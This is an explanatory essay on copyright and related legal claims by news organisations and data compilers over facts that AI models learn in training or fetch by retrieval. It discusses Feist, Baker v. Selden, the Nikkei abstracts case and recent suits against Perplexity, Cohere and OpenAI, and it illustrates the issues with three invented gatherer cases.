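# Legal claims to credit and payment for facts that AI systems use

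## Facts, the people who gather them, and how AI systems repeat them

In copyright law, a fact is a statement about the world that somebody finds rather than authors, such as the result of a laboratory test, the date of a vote or the width of a bolt. Copyright protects expression, meaning the words, selection, structure and arrangement in which an author presents facts or ideas, but anyone may repeat the facts themselves. Reporters, testing laboratories and data firms spend money or effort to find, check or assemble facts, and they have usually recovered the cost by selling the publication that carries the facts or the advertising beside it.

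Software that answers questions weakens that arrangement. A language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word) can state a fact that first appeared in an article. An answer engine searches the web and writes a reply from the pages it finds, instead of only listing links. Either way, the user may have no reason to open the article. When The New York Times sued Perplexity, which runs an answer engine, it cited a finding that AI search engines send roughly 96% less referral traffic to news sites and blogs, according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). The figure comes from TollBit, a content-licensing platform with a commercial interest in the matter. Perplexity has replied in court that no author can own facts or ideas. Experts who spoke to the legal news service Law360 for *News Orgs Need To Show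 AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said publishers must show that chatbots use their prose and not merely their facts, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

### Credit, payment and control

People who gather facts and complain that "they took our work" may want credit, payment or control. Credit means being named as the source of a fact. Payment means money owed for using the fact, whether as damages, a licence fee or a royalty set by statute. Control means the power to forbid the use or allow it only on certain terms.

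Credit, payment and control can each exist without the others. An answer engine can put a newspaper's name and a link beside every sentence without paying the newspaper, and if few readers follow the link, the credit brings in little money. A developer can buy a licence to an archive and train a model that later states facts from it without naming the source. A legislature can set a royalty that every user must pay and no gatherer may refuse, which gives gatherers payment but removes their control. A publisher that blocks AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, has some control but earns nothing from it.

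An AI company may be willing to pay a publisher but still disagree with it over how the material can be used. In autumn 2025, CNN and Perplexity agreed on preliminary terms under which Perplexity would pay to give some of its subscribers access to CNN's paywalled stories. According to CNN's *Complaint* (2026), the final contract fell through over several issues, including limits on how Perplexity could use CNN's material in its answers. CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026.

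Control is the strongest of the three rights for the gatherer because its holder can trade it for the other two. A newspaper that can refuse permission can demand payment and credit in exchange for granting it, while a newspaper with only a right to credit has little to bargain with. Control is also the hardest to justify to everyone else. A power to stop a company from repeating that a water supply is unsafe is, in effect, a power over the people who drink the water. A right to be named or paid does not restrict them in the same way, though a high enough price might.

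### Training: how a model comes to hold a fact

AI systems get the facts they state from training and retrieval. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of text, after which the model can state facts without consulting a source. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains the steps to lawyers. The Office released a pre-publication version in May 2025 and had not published a final one when the law firm Lowenstein Sandler commented on the report in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026).

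A model begins as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. The developer feeds it text, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the words or pieces of words that could come next. Software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the one that actually follows more likely. For example, training on "the bridge opened in 1932" raises the probability of "1932" after "the bridge opened in". Repeated over a vast amount of text, this process makes the model fluent and able to reproduce many dates, names and quantities.

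A language model rarely learns a fact from a single passage. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised that probability a little, and the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models on a version of Wikipedia in which they had marked every mention of every person, place and thing, so they could count exposures directly. They then asked the models factual questions. How often a question's subject and answer appeared in the same passage predicted success better than the popularity of either one's Wikipedia page. The models got about 66% right where the pair appeared together often and about 7% right overall. Commercial models are far larger and do much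 better, so these percentages don't show how well current products perform, but those models probably also depend on repetition to some degree.

A model can learn a gatherer's facts from retellings by others. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 36 documents that their models had not seen in training (computer science papers, US appellate opinions and medical case reports) and had another model rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then continued training a seven-billion-parameter model on either the originals or only the rewritings, with the same amount of relevant text in each case. On multiple-choice questions about facts in the originals, the model scored 34.3% before this training, 37.2% after training on the originals and 42.3% after training on the rewritings alone. The model trained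 only on rewritings was worse at completing phrases from the originals. The differences are modest, and a machine wrote the retellings. Still, the results matter to people who gather facts because they show that a model can learn the content of a document it never processed while retaining less of its wording.

Some developers now produce retellings on purpose, as training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a training set of 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model wrote by rephrasing web pages. The method in *AFCS* (2026) first extracts individual facts from a source text, then generates new training text from them. A model trained on such text may never process a sentence written by the person who gathered the facts, although an earlier program did.

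Most of the copying in this route happens before and during training, out of public view. Developers download pages, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and make filtered or cleaned versions. Cleaning removes navigation buttons and "read more" prompts and, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, sometimes the name of the author or owner. The developer then copies the finished dataset to fast storage, and the training software makes temporary copies as it processes the text in batches. Some developers discard the data afterwards, but the Office cites public reports that major developers often keep it for later projects.

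Companies and publishers dispute whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. Google told the Office that the model contains no copy of the training data. News and music publishers pointed to models that had reproduced their text or lyrics nearly word for word. The Office takes a middle position. It says that if a model can reproduce a passage that nobody supplied in the prompt, the passage must exist in the weights in some form, and that how often this happens varies from model to model. One study it discusses found that a model had memorised at least one percent of a dataset of more than 200 million documents. When a user asks an ordinary factual question, the model normally states the fact in new words, without consulting a source page and usually without any record of where the fact came from.

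### Retrieval: how a system fetches a fact on request

A model cannot learn in training about events that happened after its training text ended. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect with 2,350 multiple-choice questions generated from a single day's news in March 2025. Given only the question and its four options, the largest models in three openly available families scored between 54% and 57%. Guessing would have scored 25%, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to continuing stories on which the models already had background. When the models were also given the article behind each question, all but the smallest scored around 95%. A fairly small model given the top three results of a keyword search over the day's news scored 93.5%. These models date from 2025 and newer ones have learned more, but making a model larger does not give it yesterday's news.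 Fresh facts reach users through retrieval, which means fetching documents when somebody asks a question and giving them to the model to write from.

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, an AI system takes the user's question, often turns it into one or more search queries, collects the text of the best results, and passes that text to the model with the question. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which show won the drama prize at the 2024 Emmys. The assistant generates a query such as "2024 emmy awards outstanding drama winner" and a search engine runs it. The system then copies the full text of articles from CBS, Billboard and others, which the model uses as context to supply the one title the user wanted.

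An AI company can copy those articles into its own database in advance and search that, or its system can go to a search engine or website when a user asks a question. The researchers who introduced the technique used the first design, downloading Wikipedia and cutting it into 100-word pieces. If CNN is right about its methods, Perplexity uses both, searching an index of hundreds of billions of web pages and fetching pages live. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said in 2023 that it gathered material at least every few hours. To use a story only minutes old, it would therefore need to fetch the page live or gather material much more often.

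The stored database is a lasting copy. A live fetch may leave only a brief one, though many chat products keep conversation histories, which can include the retrieved text. The user generally sees only the reply, which may paraphrase the source, condense it or repeat passages word for word. But publishers suing the AI company Cohere allege that users of its developer interface could open a panel and read retrieved articles in full.

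AI systems can credit sources more easily for facts they retrieve than for facts they learned in training. A retrieval system has a record of the pages it just fetched and can name them beside its answer, though they may not include the page of whoever first found the fact. Ordinary training does not attach sources to the facts stored in a model's weights.

### The scoop, the ratings and the table

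The following cases are invented. The newspaper, the magazine and the firm do not exist, and the figures are made up to be plausible.

A regional newspaper spends $150,000 and seven months proving that a city hid 212 failed lead tests. Four minutes after the story goes online, an answer engine repeats the finding to its users in its own words. A model trained a year later can also state it, without searching. By then other papers, the city council and perhaps an encyclopedia will have repeated the finding, so the model may have learned it even if its training text never included the newspaper's page. The newspaper loses readers, and the subscriptions and advertising that come with them, during the short time when nobody else has the story.

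A magazine tests 40 air purifiers and ranks them. A shopper asks an AI system which one to buy and gets the name of the winner, perhaps with the runner-up. A ranking takes more judgment than a count of failed lead tests, because the magazine had to decide how much quietness should count against cleaning power as well as take measurements. The ranking stays useful for a year or two, until the models on sale change. The magazine loses a sale or a visit from a shopper who needed only the top of the ranking.

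A firm spends $400,000 a year collecting and checking 60,000 spare-part dimensions from manufacturers' sheets, or a little under $7 each. It takes no measurements itself. Anyone could find a given number on the maker's own sheet, but the firm's customers pay to have the whole set in one place with the errors removed. A mechanic asks an AI system for the inner diameter of a bearing and gets it. Few passages are likely to state that number, so if the repetition findings hold for larger models, the system more likely retrieved it than learned it in training, although a developer that obtained the whole table could also train on it. The firm lost a subscriber, who now looks up parts one at a time for free.

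The three gatherers would not all want the same remedy. Credit is valuable to the newspaper, because being known as the paper that exposed the city may win it subscribers and sources. It also has some value to the magazine, whose name is a reason to trust the ranking. It is worth almost nothing to the firm, since a mechanic who has the right diameter doesn't need to know who checked it.

Which legal theory, if any, reaches the scoop, the ratings or the table, and would it give the gatherer credit, payment or control?

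## Why copyright leaves facts unowned

Copyright is the obvious first claim for the newspaper, the magazine and the firm. The newspaper owns the copyright in its story and the magazine in its review, and the firm may own one in its table. But copyright protects expression, not facts, so whether any of them can use it against an AI system depends on where the line between the two falls. Lawyers call this the idea-expression distinction because it leaves ideas free as well. In the United States, the rule grew out of a dispute over account books.

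### The book and the system

*A Turning Point in Copyright* (Samuelson, 2004) credits Charles Selden, chief accountant to the treasurer of Hamilton County, Ohio, with six books on a condensed method of bookkeeping. His method gave the same results as double-entry bookkeeping, but its columns and headings fit a day's, a week's or a month's business onto one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books that used a similar plan but arranged the columns differently. After Selden died, his heir sued Baker, arguing that the copyright in the books had to cover the forms as well, because nobody could use the system without much the same lines and headings.

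In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the copyright in Selden's book explaining a bookkeeping method did not cover the method itself. Justice Bradley compared Selden to a doctor who publishes a book about a new medicine. The doctor can stop others from printing the book, but he needs a patent to stop them from making the medicine, and the Patent Office grants one only after checking that the invention is new. Copyright attaches to a book without any such check. Bradley added that people publish useful books to spread knowledge, and that this purpose would be defeated if applying the knowledge counted as piracy. Where readers cannot apply a method without the book's diagrams or forms, they may use those too, as "necessary incidents to the art", but they may not reprint them in a rival textbook.

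Lawyers trace the rule of merger to that passage. Expression merges with an idea or fact when there are only a few ways to put it, and copyright then protects none of them, because whoever owned them all would own the idea or fact. Suppose a newspaper reports, "The city hid 212 failed lead tests." A rival can write that the city concealed 212 failed tests for lead, or put the number first, but there are few other ways to say it, so a newspaper that owned its sentence and every close variant would own the finding.

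Judges disagree about how few possible wordings an idea must have before merger denies them copyright. In 1967 a federal appeals court used merger to refuse protection to the rules of a sweepstakes. In 2005 a federal court in Pennsylvania sided, at a preliminary stage, with a pesticide maker against a rival that had copied the maker's label directions, even though the rival was selling the same formula after the patent had expired. Silbey, in *A Matter of Facts* (2024), a history of how American copyright came to exclude facts, calls the pesticide ruling a particularly bad mistake because the directions describe the safest way to use a dangerous product.

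Congress wrote the principle of *Baker* into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act of 1976, which denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however a work describes it. The list does not include the word "fact". Section 103(b) limits the copyright in a compilation to what the compiler contributed and excludes the "preexisting material".

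### News in the Berne Convention

The Berne Convention of 1886, the main international copyright treaty, does not protect "news of the day" or "miscellaneous facts having the character of mere items of press information" (Article 2(8), in the text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property). This could mean that news articles are unprotected so that information can circulate, or only that a bare item of news is not an author's work. Ricketson and Ginsburg (2016), in *Intellectual Property in News?*, reviewed the conference records and chose the second, narrower reading. A committee at the 1967 Stockholm conference had reported that news items lack the attributes of a work, but that journalists' articles are protected so far as they are literary works.

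The same records show that the treaty nearly gave news gatherers credit. Before the Berlin conference of 1908, the German government and the treaty's bureau proposed a duty to name the source of telegraphed or telephoned news for 24 hours after its first publication. The conference committee first accepted a duty to name sources, then dropped it, reasoning that it would protect a commercial interest rather than authorship. The committee left such interests to other laws, particularly unfair competition law. A country can therefore give newspapers a claim over fresh facts without breaching Berne, and Berne does not require it to give foreign newspapers the same claim.

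### The telephone directory

Some American courts had meanwhile used copyright to reward the effort of collecting facts. In a 1922 case about a jewellery trade directory, an appeals court reasoned that a man who walks through a town writing down the inhabitants' names, occupations and street numbers gains authorship of what he collects. Anyone else who wanted the same list had to collect the information themselves. Lawyers called this the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, and it lasted until the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991).

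Rural was a telephone company in northwest Kansas. State rules required it to publish a directory, which it gave away and funded with advertisements in the yellow pages. Feist published directories covering several companies' territories and competed for the same advertisers. It offered to pay all 11 telephone companies in the region for their listings, and only Rural refused. A trial court found that Rural had refused in order to extend its telephone monopoly into advertising.

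Feist used the listings anyway. It dropped several thousand that lay outside its area and hired people to check the remaining 4,935, who often added a street address. Even so, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in its directory matched Rural's exactly, and four of those were subscribers Rural had invented to catch copiers. Rural argued that Feist should have collected the information itself, by going door to door or telephoning people. Two lower courts agreed with Rural, but the Supreme Court reversed them without dissent.

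Justice O'Connor began with the tension between two settled rules, that nobody can own a fact and that copyright can cover a compilation made up entirely of facts. She resolved it through the requirement of originality, which means that the author created the work independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The first person to report a fact has discovered it rather than created it, just as a census taker copies a population figure from the world. A compiler can still be creative in choosing and ordering facts, and copyright covers that selection and arrangement. O'Connor called this protection "thin" because a competitor may take every fact in the compilation as long as its own work does not use the same selection and arrangement. Rural's directory did not qualify even for this protection, because it listed everyone with a telephone by name, town and number, in alphabetical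 order, which she thought "practically inevitable".

The Court conceded that it may seem unfair for others to use a compiler's work without paying. But it drew the originality requirement from the Constitution, which empowers Congress to protect the "writings" of "authors", so Congress cannot restore copyright for effort by amending the Copyright Act. Compilers who want to be rewarded for their effort have to rely on another kind of law. The opinion quoted a treatise suggesting that unfair competition law might sometimes provide a remedy, and the European Union later created the database right for this purpose.

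Copyright gives compilations of facts only thin protection, as Experian's case against Nationwide Marketing Services shows. Experian, a credit-reporting company, had a database of more than 250 million consumer records. According to Stanford's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc. v. Nationwide Marketing Services, Inc* (2018), a summary of the ruling, the federal appeals court for the western states held that copyright covered the company's pairings of names and addresses as a compilation. Experian still lost because it had not shown a "bodily appropriation" of its work. A competitor may hold much of the same data without having copied the compilation in that sense.

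### Numbers that somebody had to judge

The line between finding and creating facts is less clear than O'Connor suggested. Rural had assigned the telephone numbers itself, so they did originate with Rural, as Silbey points out, building on work by the legal scholar Wendy Gordon. The Court treated them as facts that already existed. Scholars call information that would not exist if somebody had not produced it "created facts". Creating a telephone number takes almost no judgment, but some created facts require a good deal, and three American appeals rulings show how courts have handled them.

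Maclean Hunter published the Red Book, a guide in which editors estimated what each model of used car would sell for in different regions over the coming weeks. A company called CCC loaded the values into its own computer service. The trial judge considered the values facts, like the telephone numbers in *Feist*. In 1994 the appeals court in New York disagreed because the editors had used professional judgment to make predictions, rather than reporting past prices or deriving figures mechanically from data. The court also declined to apply merger, the rule that copyright does not protect expression inseparable from its idea. It reasoned that the rule matters most for ideas that explain something or solve a problem, and less for ideas that carry their author's opinion.

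In *CDN Inc. v. Kapes* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that the wholesale prices in CDN's guide to collectible coins were original enough for copyright. The prices were CDN's own best estimates, based on auctions, dealers' offers and the state of the market. Kenneth Kapes, a dealer in Ohio, used a computer program to turn wholesale prices into the retail prices on his website, and acknowledged using CDN's. The Ninth Circuit still cites the decision in its notes on jury instructions as an example of a compilation original enough for copyright.

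In 2007 the New York Mercantile Exchange lost a copyright suit against a rival, IntercontinentalExchange, which had used its settlement prices to settle the rival's own contracts. The New York exchange set a settlement price for each futures contract at the close of trading, which determined how much traders owed one another that day. For contract months with little trading, a committee had to use some judgment. The same appeals court that had protected the Red Book thought it a close question whether the committee created the prices or found them, and decided the case on merger. The committee was trying to state what the market thought a contract was worth at that moment, and competent people would arrive at nearly the same figure, so protecting the figure would have meant protecting the market value itself.

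Together, the rulings suggest a rough test. If other competent people would reach the same number from the same evidence, the number is like a measurement, and anyone can use it. If they would reasonably differ, it is more like an opinion, which its author can own. No court has adopted the test in those words, and it leaves many cases unclear.

The magazine's ratings combine facts and judgments. Its measurements of how loud each air purifier was and how fast it cleaned the air are facts, because anyone with the same equipment would get similar readings. The overall scores are judgments, because another tester could reasonably have given quietness more or less weight and ranked another machine first. The scores and the order of all 40 machines therefore resemble the Red Book's values. But an AI system that names the winner takes almost nothing from them. The name belongs to the manufacturer,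 and the machine's first-place ranking is a fact about the magazine that can be stated in only a few ways.

### Whether the exclusion rests on the statute

Silbey thinks lawyers take the exclusion of facts too much for granted. Section 102(b) does not contain the word "facts", and the legislative history of the 1976 Act has almost nothing on the subject. In *Feist*, the Court relied on a treatise that equated facts with "discoveries", although that word means inventions in the Constitution's copyright and patent clause. The older cases it relied on were not about facts. *Baker* was about a method, and another was about whether a photograph of Oscar Wilde had an author. Silbey explains the exclusion through the history of institutions instead. As science, journalism and the law built up professional standards in the early twentieth century, people came to treat what those professions produced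 as established fact.

Silbey wants copyright to exclude more, though this may sound like support for gatherers' claims. She would define facts as knowledge that people produce within such institutions and by their standards, even when producing it takes skill and money. Much of the Red Book would then be free to copy, since its publisher wanted people to treat its values as authoritative, and insurers and some state laws did. She accepts that a competitor probably could not copy the whole book. She thinks people who produce knowledge should earn a living, but by means other than copyright.

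Blaszczyk replied a year later in the same journal with *Copyright Doctrine Before the Tribunal of Science* (2025), which agrees that facts should be free but doubts that the law has a gap to fill. The Copyright Act protects only "original works of authorship", a fact is not original, and section 103(b) excludes preexisting material from a compilation's copyright. Copyright Office regulations dating from 1957 bar registration of works that consist entirely of common information with no original authorship. The TRIPS agreement of 1994 and the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 protect expression but not ideas, and compilations but not the data in them. Even Australian courts, which long accepted labour as a basis for copyright, refused to let anyone own a fact.

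He objects that Silbey's remedy would remove copyright from too much. If the output of expert institutions were free to use because experts produced it, newspapers would lose the copyright in their articles, and he and Silbey would lose the copyright in their own exchange. He also does not see how calling the Red Book's values facts would make it easier to decide how much of the book a competitor may take.

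Blaszczyk has the stronger argument about the statute. The missing word matters little because the originality requirement, which is constitutional, has the same effect. Silbey's history is more useful for borderline cases. Professional judgment always reflects the person who exercises it, so a test that requires only a spark of creativity will tend to turn expert findings into property. If a court adopted Silbey's reading, the magazine would lose most of its claim to the ratings. The positions of the newspaper and the firm would barely change, because nobody in this debate thinks they own their facts.

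### Why leave facts free?

Copyright protects what authors create, and nobody creates a fact, so nobody should get a copyright by reporting one. This follows almost from the definitions, but it shows only that copyright is the wrong law for rewarding people who gather facts. It leaves open whether some other law should require that they be paid. The argument is also weaker when a reported fact depends on judgment, which is why the coin prices were a hard case.

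A further premise is that later work needs earlier facts. If Rural had won, Feist's staff would have had to canvass thousands of households for information already in print, and the work behind one list would have been done twice. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted an older ruling that described such repetition as the "wasted effort" the rule on facts exists to prevent. The same argument applies to any law that forces people to gather facts again, not only to copyright. However, it assumes that somebody gathered the facts the first time.

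Leaving facts unowned also protects free speech. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, a 1985 case about President Ford's memoirs, the Supreme Court treated the freedom to repeat facts and ideas as part of what reconciles copyright with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Residents lose very little if they have to write their own paragraph instead of reprinting the newspaper's, but they can hardly discuss the scandal if they may not mention the 212 failed lead tests. An Australian judge quoted by Blaszczyk made the same point in 1937, saying that the first person to announce that a man fell off a bus cannot stop others from saying so.

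The free speech argument is strongest against letting anyone control the use of facts, at least on matters of public concern, and much weaker against requiring credit or a modest payment.

### The gatherer's cost

The argument for protecting facts is economic. The firm spends nearly $7 to obtain and check each dimension in its table. A competitor can copy the table for almost nothing and sell it for anything above the cost of running a website. If the firm matches that price, it cannot recover its $400,000 a year, and if it does not, its customers leave. A firm that expects this will check fewer dimensions or never start, which leaves fewer facts for anyone to copy. The premise that later work needs earlier facts therefore also supports protecting them.

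Two American scholars made this case before *Feist*, and the Court cited both. Robert Denicola argued in 1981 that copyright's vocabulary suits nonfiction badly because it ties originality to the wording, when much of the value lies in collecting the facts. He wanted the law to protect the collection as a whole without letting anyone own any individual fact in it. In 1990, Jane Ginsburg favoured protecting works whose value lies in information, but would have made the owners license some later uses at a set price. Gatherers would have been paid but lost part of their control. After *Feist* she complained, in a passage Blaszczyk quotes, that the Court had ignored "the elasticity of the concept of original authorship". By making originality a constitutional matter, the Court had also stopped Congress from weighing the economics for itself within copyright.

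Legislators have sometimes accepted the argument and granted short-term rights in news. In the 1870s Australian newspapers would soon be paying for news by international telegraph, and they feared that rivals would reprint it the same day. Ricketson and Ginsburg describe how Victoria, South Australia and Western Australia responded with exclusive rights lasting between 16 and 48 hours. Victoria's Act of 1871 covered the "intelligence" in a message as well as its words, so rivals could not avoid it by paraphrasing. The Act expired at the end of 1872, before the telegraph link was complete, so we can learn little from it about whether such a right brings in more news.

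*Feist* was a poor test of the cost argument. Rural collected its subscribers' names in the course of selling them telephone service, had to publish the directory by law, and paid for it with advertising, so it would have kept gathering the names whatever the Court decided. The newspaper and the firm lack these advantages. Against their position, Silbey cites a copyright casebook which reports that American database production has grown without copyright in facts, while a European Union study found that the Union's own database right had not increased production there. The American growth is fair evidence that contracts, passwords and speed to market can often replace ownership. But customers in that industry still had to come to the database, and the mechanic who gets his bearing size from an AI system does not.

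### What copyright gives the three gatherers

The newspaper's copyright covers the words of its lead-test story and the original way it selected and structured its material, but not the number 212, the finding that the city hid the tests, or the dates and names in the story. An answer engine that states the finding in its own words copies nothing that copyright protects. This is true even if it does so four minutes after publication and the newspaper spent seven months on the story, because copyright protects neither the freshness of news nor the work of gathering it.

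The magazine has a somewhat stronger claim. It owns its written reviews and probably the full ranking with its scores, so an AI system that reproduced all 40 places would probably be copying protected material. One that only named the winner or reported how loud a machine was would not. A court would have to draw a line somewhere between the winner and the whole list, and the cases on cars and coins do not settle where. The magazine loses its sale when the AI system names the winner, and it has no claim against that.

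The firm is worst off, although it spends the most. Each dimension comes from a manufacturer's sheet, and finding an error in a sheet is a discovery, which copyright does not protect. If the firm lists every part it can find in order of part number, its table may be as unoriginal as Rural's white pages. If it chose which parts mechanics need and devised its own categories, it has a thin copyright in those choices, but a competitor can avoid infringing it by taking the numbers and arranging them differently. An AI answer that gives one bearing's diameter does not come close to infringing it. A developer that downloads the whole table for training has at least copied the firm's choices along with the numbers. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* brought a similar dispute before the American courts, over whether a developer may copy protected material to reach unprotected material.

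## When an AI summary copies expression as well as facts

An answer engine that states only that the city hid 212 failed lead tests has taken nothing the newspaper owns. But answer engines often write several paragraphs, and the more of a story they retell, the more likely they are to copy the newspaper's wording and structure, which copyright protects. News publishers have sued several AI companies over such summaries, and federal judges in New York have begun to decide which ones are lawful.

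### The test for copying by paraphrase

A publisher that sues over a summary must own a valid copyright and prove actual copying, meaning that the defendant worked from the publisher's text instead of arriving at similar words independently. It must also prove that the summary is substantially similar to the parts of the original that copyright protects. A close paraphrase can be substantially similar even though its words differ.

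Actual copying is usually easier to prove against a retrieval system than against a model answering from training, because the model may have learned the story from retellings. Most of the dispute so far has been over substantial similarity.

Judges normally ask whether an ordinary person comparing the two works would overlook the differences and conclude that one came from the other. This test works poorly for news, because two honest accounts of one event look alike even if neither reporter has read the other's. When a work mixes facts with expression, judges therefore imagine a "more discerning" observer who ignores the facts and compares only what the author contributed. They then consider how much of that contribution the defendant took and how important that part was.

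In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Business Data, Inc.* (1999), the federal appeals court in New York applied this test to a company that did by hand much of what an answer engine does. Nikkei, a Japanese publisher of business newspapers, sued Comline, which sold English "abstracts" of news articles. Comline's editors chose the articles, translators put them into English, and rewriters gave them a consistent style. The whole process took about 36 minutes per article. Comline published about 17,000 abstracts in 1997, roughly a third of them drawn from Nikkei. It did not deny working from Nikkei's articles, but argued that it had taken only the facts.

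The judges compared 22 abstracts with the originals and found that 20 infringed. Those 20 followed Nikkei's articles sentence by sentence, in the same order, and only occasionally merged two sentences or split one. On average, an abstract used about two-thirds of the article's protected material.

The judges found that an abstract using nearly all the facts in its article did not infringe, because Comline had arranged them differently and written new sentences. They reached the same conclusion, though they called it a close case, about an abstract that closely translated only the first paragraph of a six-paragraph article, or about 20% of the text. They refused to treat 20% as a safe limit, since counting words can't decide infringement, but said a summary must copy more of a largely factual article than of a wholly original work to infringe.

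Comline also argued that 20 articles were trivial compared with the 90,000 that Nikkei published each year and Comline's own 17,000 abstracts. The court answered that each article has its own copyright. An AI company would therefore struggle to excuse an infringing summary by pointing to the millions of lawful answers its system gives. Comline's fair use defence also failed. Fair use permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and news reporting, but Comline had added almost nothing to Nikkei's articles and was competing with them.

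Crediting Nikkei did not protect Comline from copyright liability either. The court held that Comline could lawfully print Nikkei's name as its source but still had to pay for the copying. The same court had ruled in *Wainwright* (1977) that a newspaper infringed copyright by summarising a firm's reports on large companies, even though the summaries named the firm.

*Wainwright* also contains a much-quoted list of what a nonfiction writer owns: the choice of words, the way the writer organizes material and facts, the analysis of events, and the emphasis given to particular developments. In the Nikkei case, the trial judge counted it against Comline that the abstracts took the crucial facts, but the appeals court replied that crucial facts get no more protection than minor ones. "Emphasis" therefore does not cover a newspaper's judgment that the 212 failed tests are the most important part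 of its story. Anyone can take the facts in a news story, even though they may be its most valuable part.

### Two rulings from one courthouse

In April 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Sidney Stein applied the Nikkei test to summaries by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind the magazine *Mother Jones*, claimed that the summaries were unlawful "abridgments" of its articles. Judge Stein found that they were detailed and mostly in bullet points, and that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. He ruled that the summaries were not substantially similar to the articles as a matter of law, so no jury needed to consider them. He dismissed the claim with prejudice, which means the Center cannot file it again. His ruling covers only the outputs attached to the complaint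 and does not affect the Center's separate claim that the systems reproduced its text.

Seven months later, another judge of the same court let a claim over summaries proceed. Fourteen publishers, including The Atlantic, Forbes, Politico and Condé Nast, had sued Cohere, a Canadian company whose models can search the web for news, accusing it of producing verbatim copies, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries". Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim over summaries, arguing that they differed from the articles "in style, tone, length, and sentence structure", the words Judge Stein had used about the Center's bullet points. Judge McMahon (2025) refused in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*. She thought the publishers' examples disproved Cohere's argument.

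The publishers had attached 75 examples, of which they said 50 included verbatim copying and the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. When an investigator typed "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", Cohere's model allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes.

The Center had offered far less evidence. According to Advance Local Media's *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the publishers' brief against Cohere, the Center attached three examples, all lists of key points, and did not identify any verbatim copying or close paraphrase in them. The publishers had an interest in making the Center's case look weak, but Judge Stein described the outputs in much the same way. The Cohere publishers had marked copied words in blue and paraphrases in green, so the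 judge in their case could see what they objected to.

The two rulings are consistent on the law, since both judges relied on the Nikkei case and agreed that AI companies may repeat facts. Judge Stein decided that the Center could not win with its examples. Judge McMahon decided only that the publishers' claim was plausible enough to continue, and did not find that Cohere had infringed anything.

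But her ruling gives little guidance on genuine summaries, because an output that reproduces eight paragraphs out of ten is a copy, whatever the publishers call it. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, suggests that Cohere may have meant to challenge only the claims over outputs that were not verbatim, and that the judge did not read its motion that way. She did not assess the 25 mixed examples individually, and some might fail under Judge Stein's reasoning.

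### Synonyms, order and percentages

One of the mixed examples shows what the parties will have to argue about. *The Oregonian* had reported on new rules about political expression in Portland's schools. Cohere's summary followed the article's order, giving the new rule, then how it came about, then the teachers' union's objections. Both texts used the phrases "walls in the classroom" and "approved curriculum". The article described a guide "drawing pushback" after a "districtwide upheaval", and the summary described one that "faced backlash" after a "dust-up in the district".

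Advance Local Media and the other publishers argue that the article's structure is neither chronological nor obvious. This seems the weaker half of their argument, since many reporters would put a new rule first and the reaction to it last. "Approved curriculum" is probably just the schools' own term. The run of synonyms is better evidence, because the facts don't require a writer to replace one phrase after another with a near equivalent. Comline's translators did something close to that.

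The percentage copied will not settle such cases. Cohere asked the court to dismiss a *Toronto Star* example because the summary had copied or paraphrased only 19.9% of the article, and Judge McMahon declined, citing the Nikkei court's refusal to set a threshold. The percentage also depends on whether the copied words are measured against the summary or the article. In another example, 140 of the summary's 201 words were copied or paraphrased from a 307-word article, which is about 70% of the summary but equal to about 46% of the article's length. The publishers cite a 2013 ruling against Meltwater, a news-monitoring service, over items that contained between 4.5% and 61% of the original stories.

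The publishers will also have to show how often ordinary users receive such outputs. Their investigators wrote the prompts, and Cohere says the investigators broke its terms of service to get the results. Judge McMahon found the examples sufficient at this stage because outsiders cannot see what other users receive. ChatGPT Is Eating the World expects this question to matter more later. It notes that the judge in a British case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, gave less weight to investigators' results than to evidence of normal use.

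### Why summaries of novels are different

In October 2025 Judge Stein reached the opposite result on a summary of a novel. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he refused to dismiss a claim by George R.R. Martin and other authors over ChatGPT's outputs. One output summarised *A Game of Thrones*, including the exile of the last Targaryens and Daenerys's marriage to a warlord. According to Law360, the judge wrote that a discerning observer could easily find the summary substantially similar to the book because it repeated the plot, characters and themes. He added that he was expressing no view on fair use.

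The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects that this reasoning would make short summaries of popular fiction very likely to infringe unless they qualify as fair use. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, he calls the ruling an assault on the idea-expression distinction for fiction and warns that it puts thousands of Wikipedia entries at risk.

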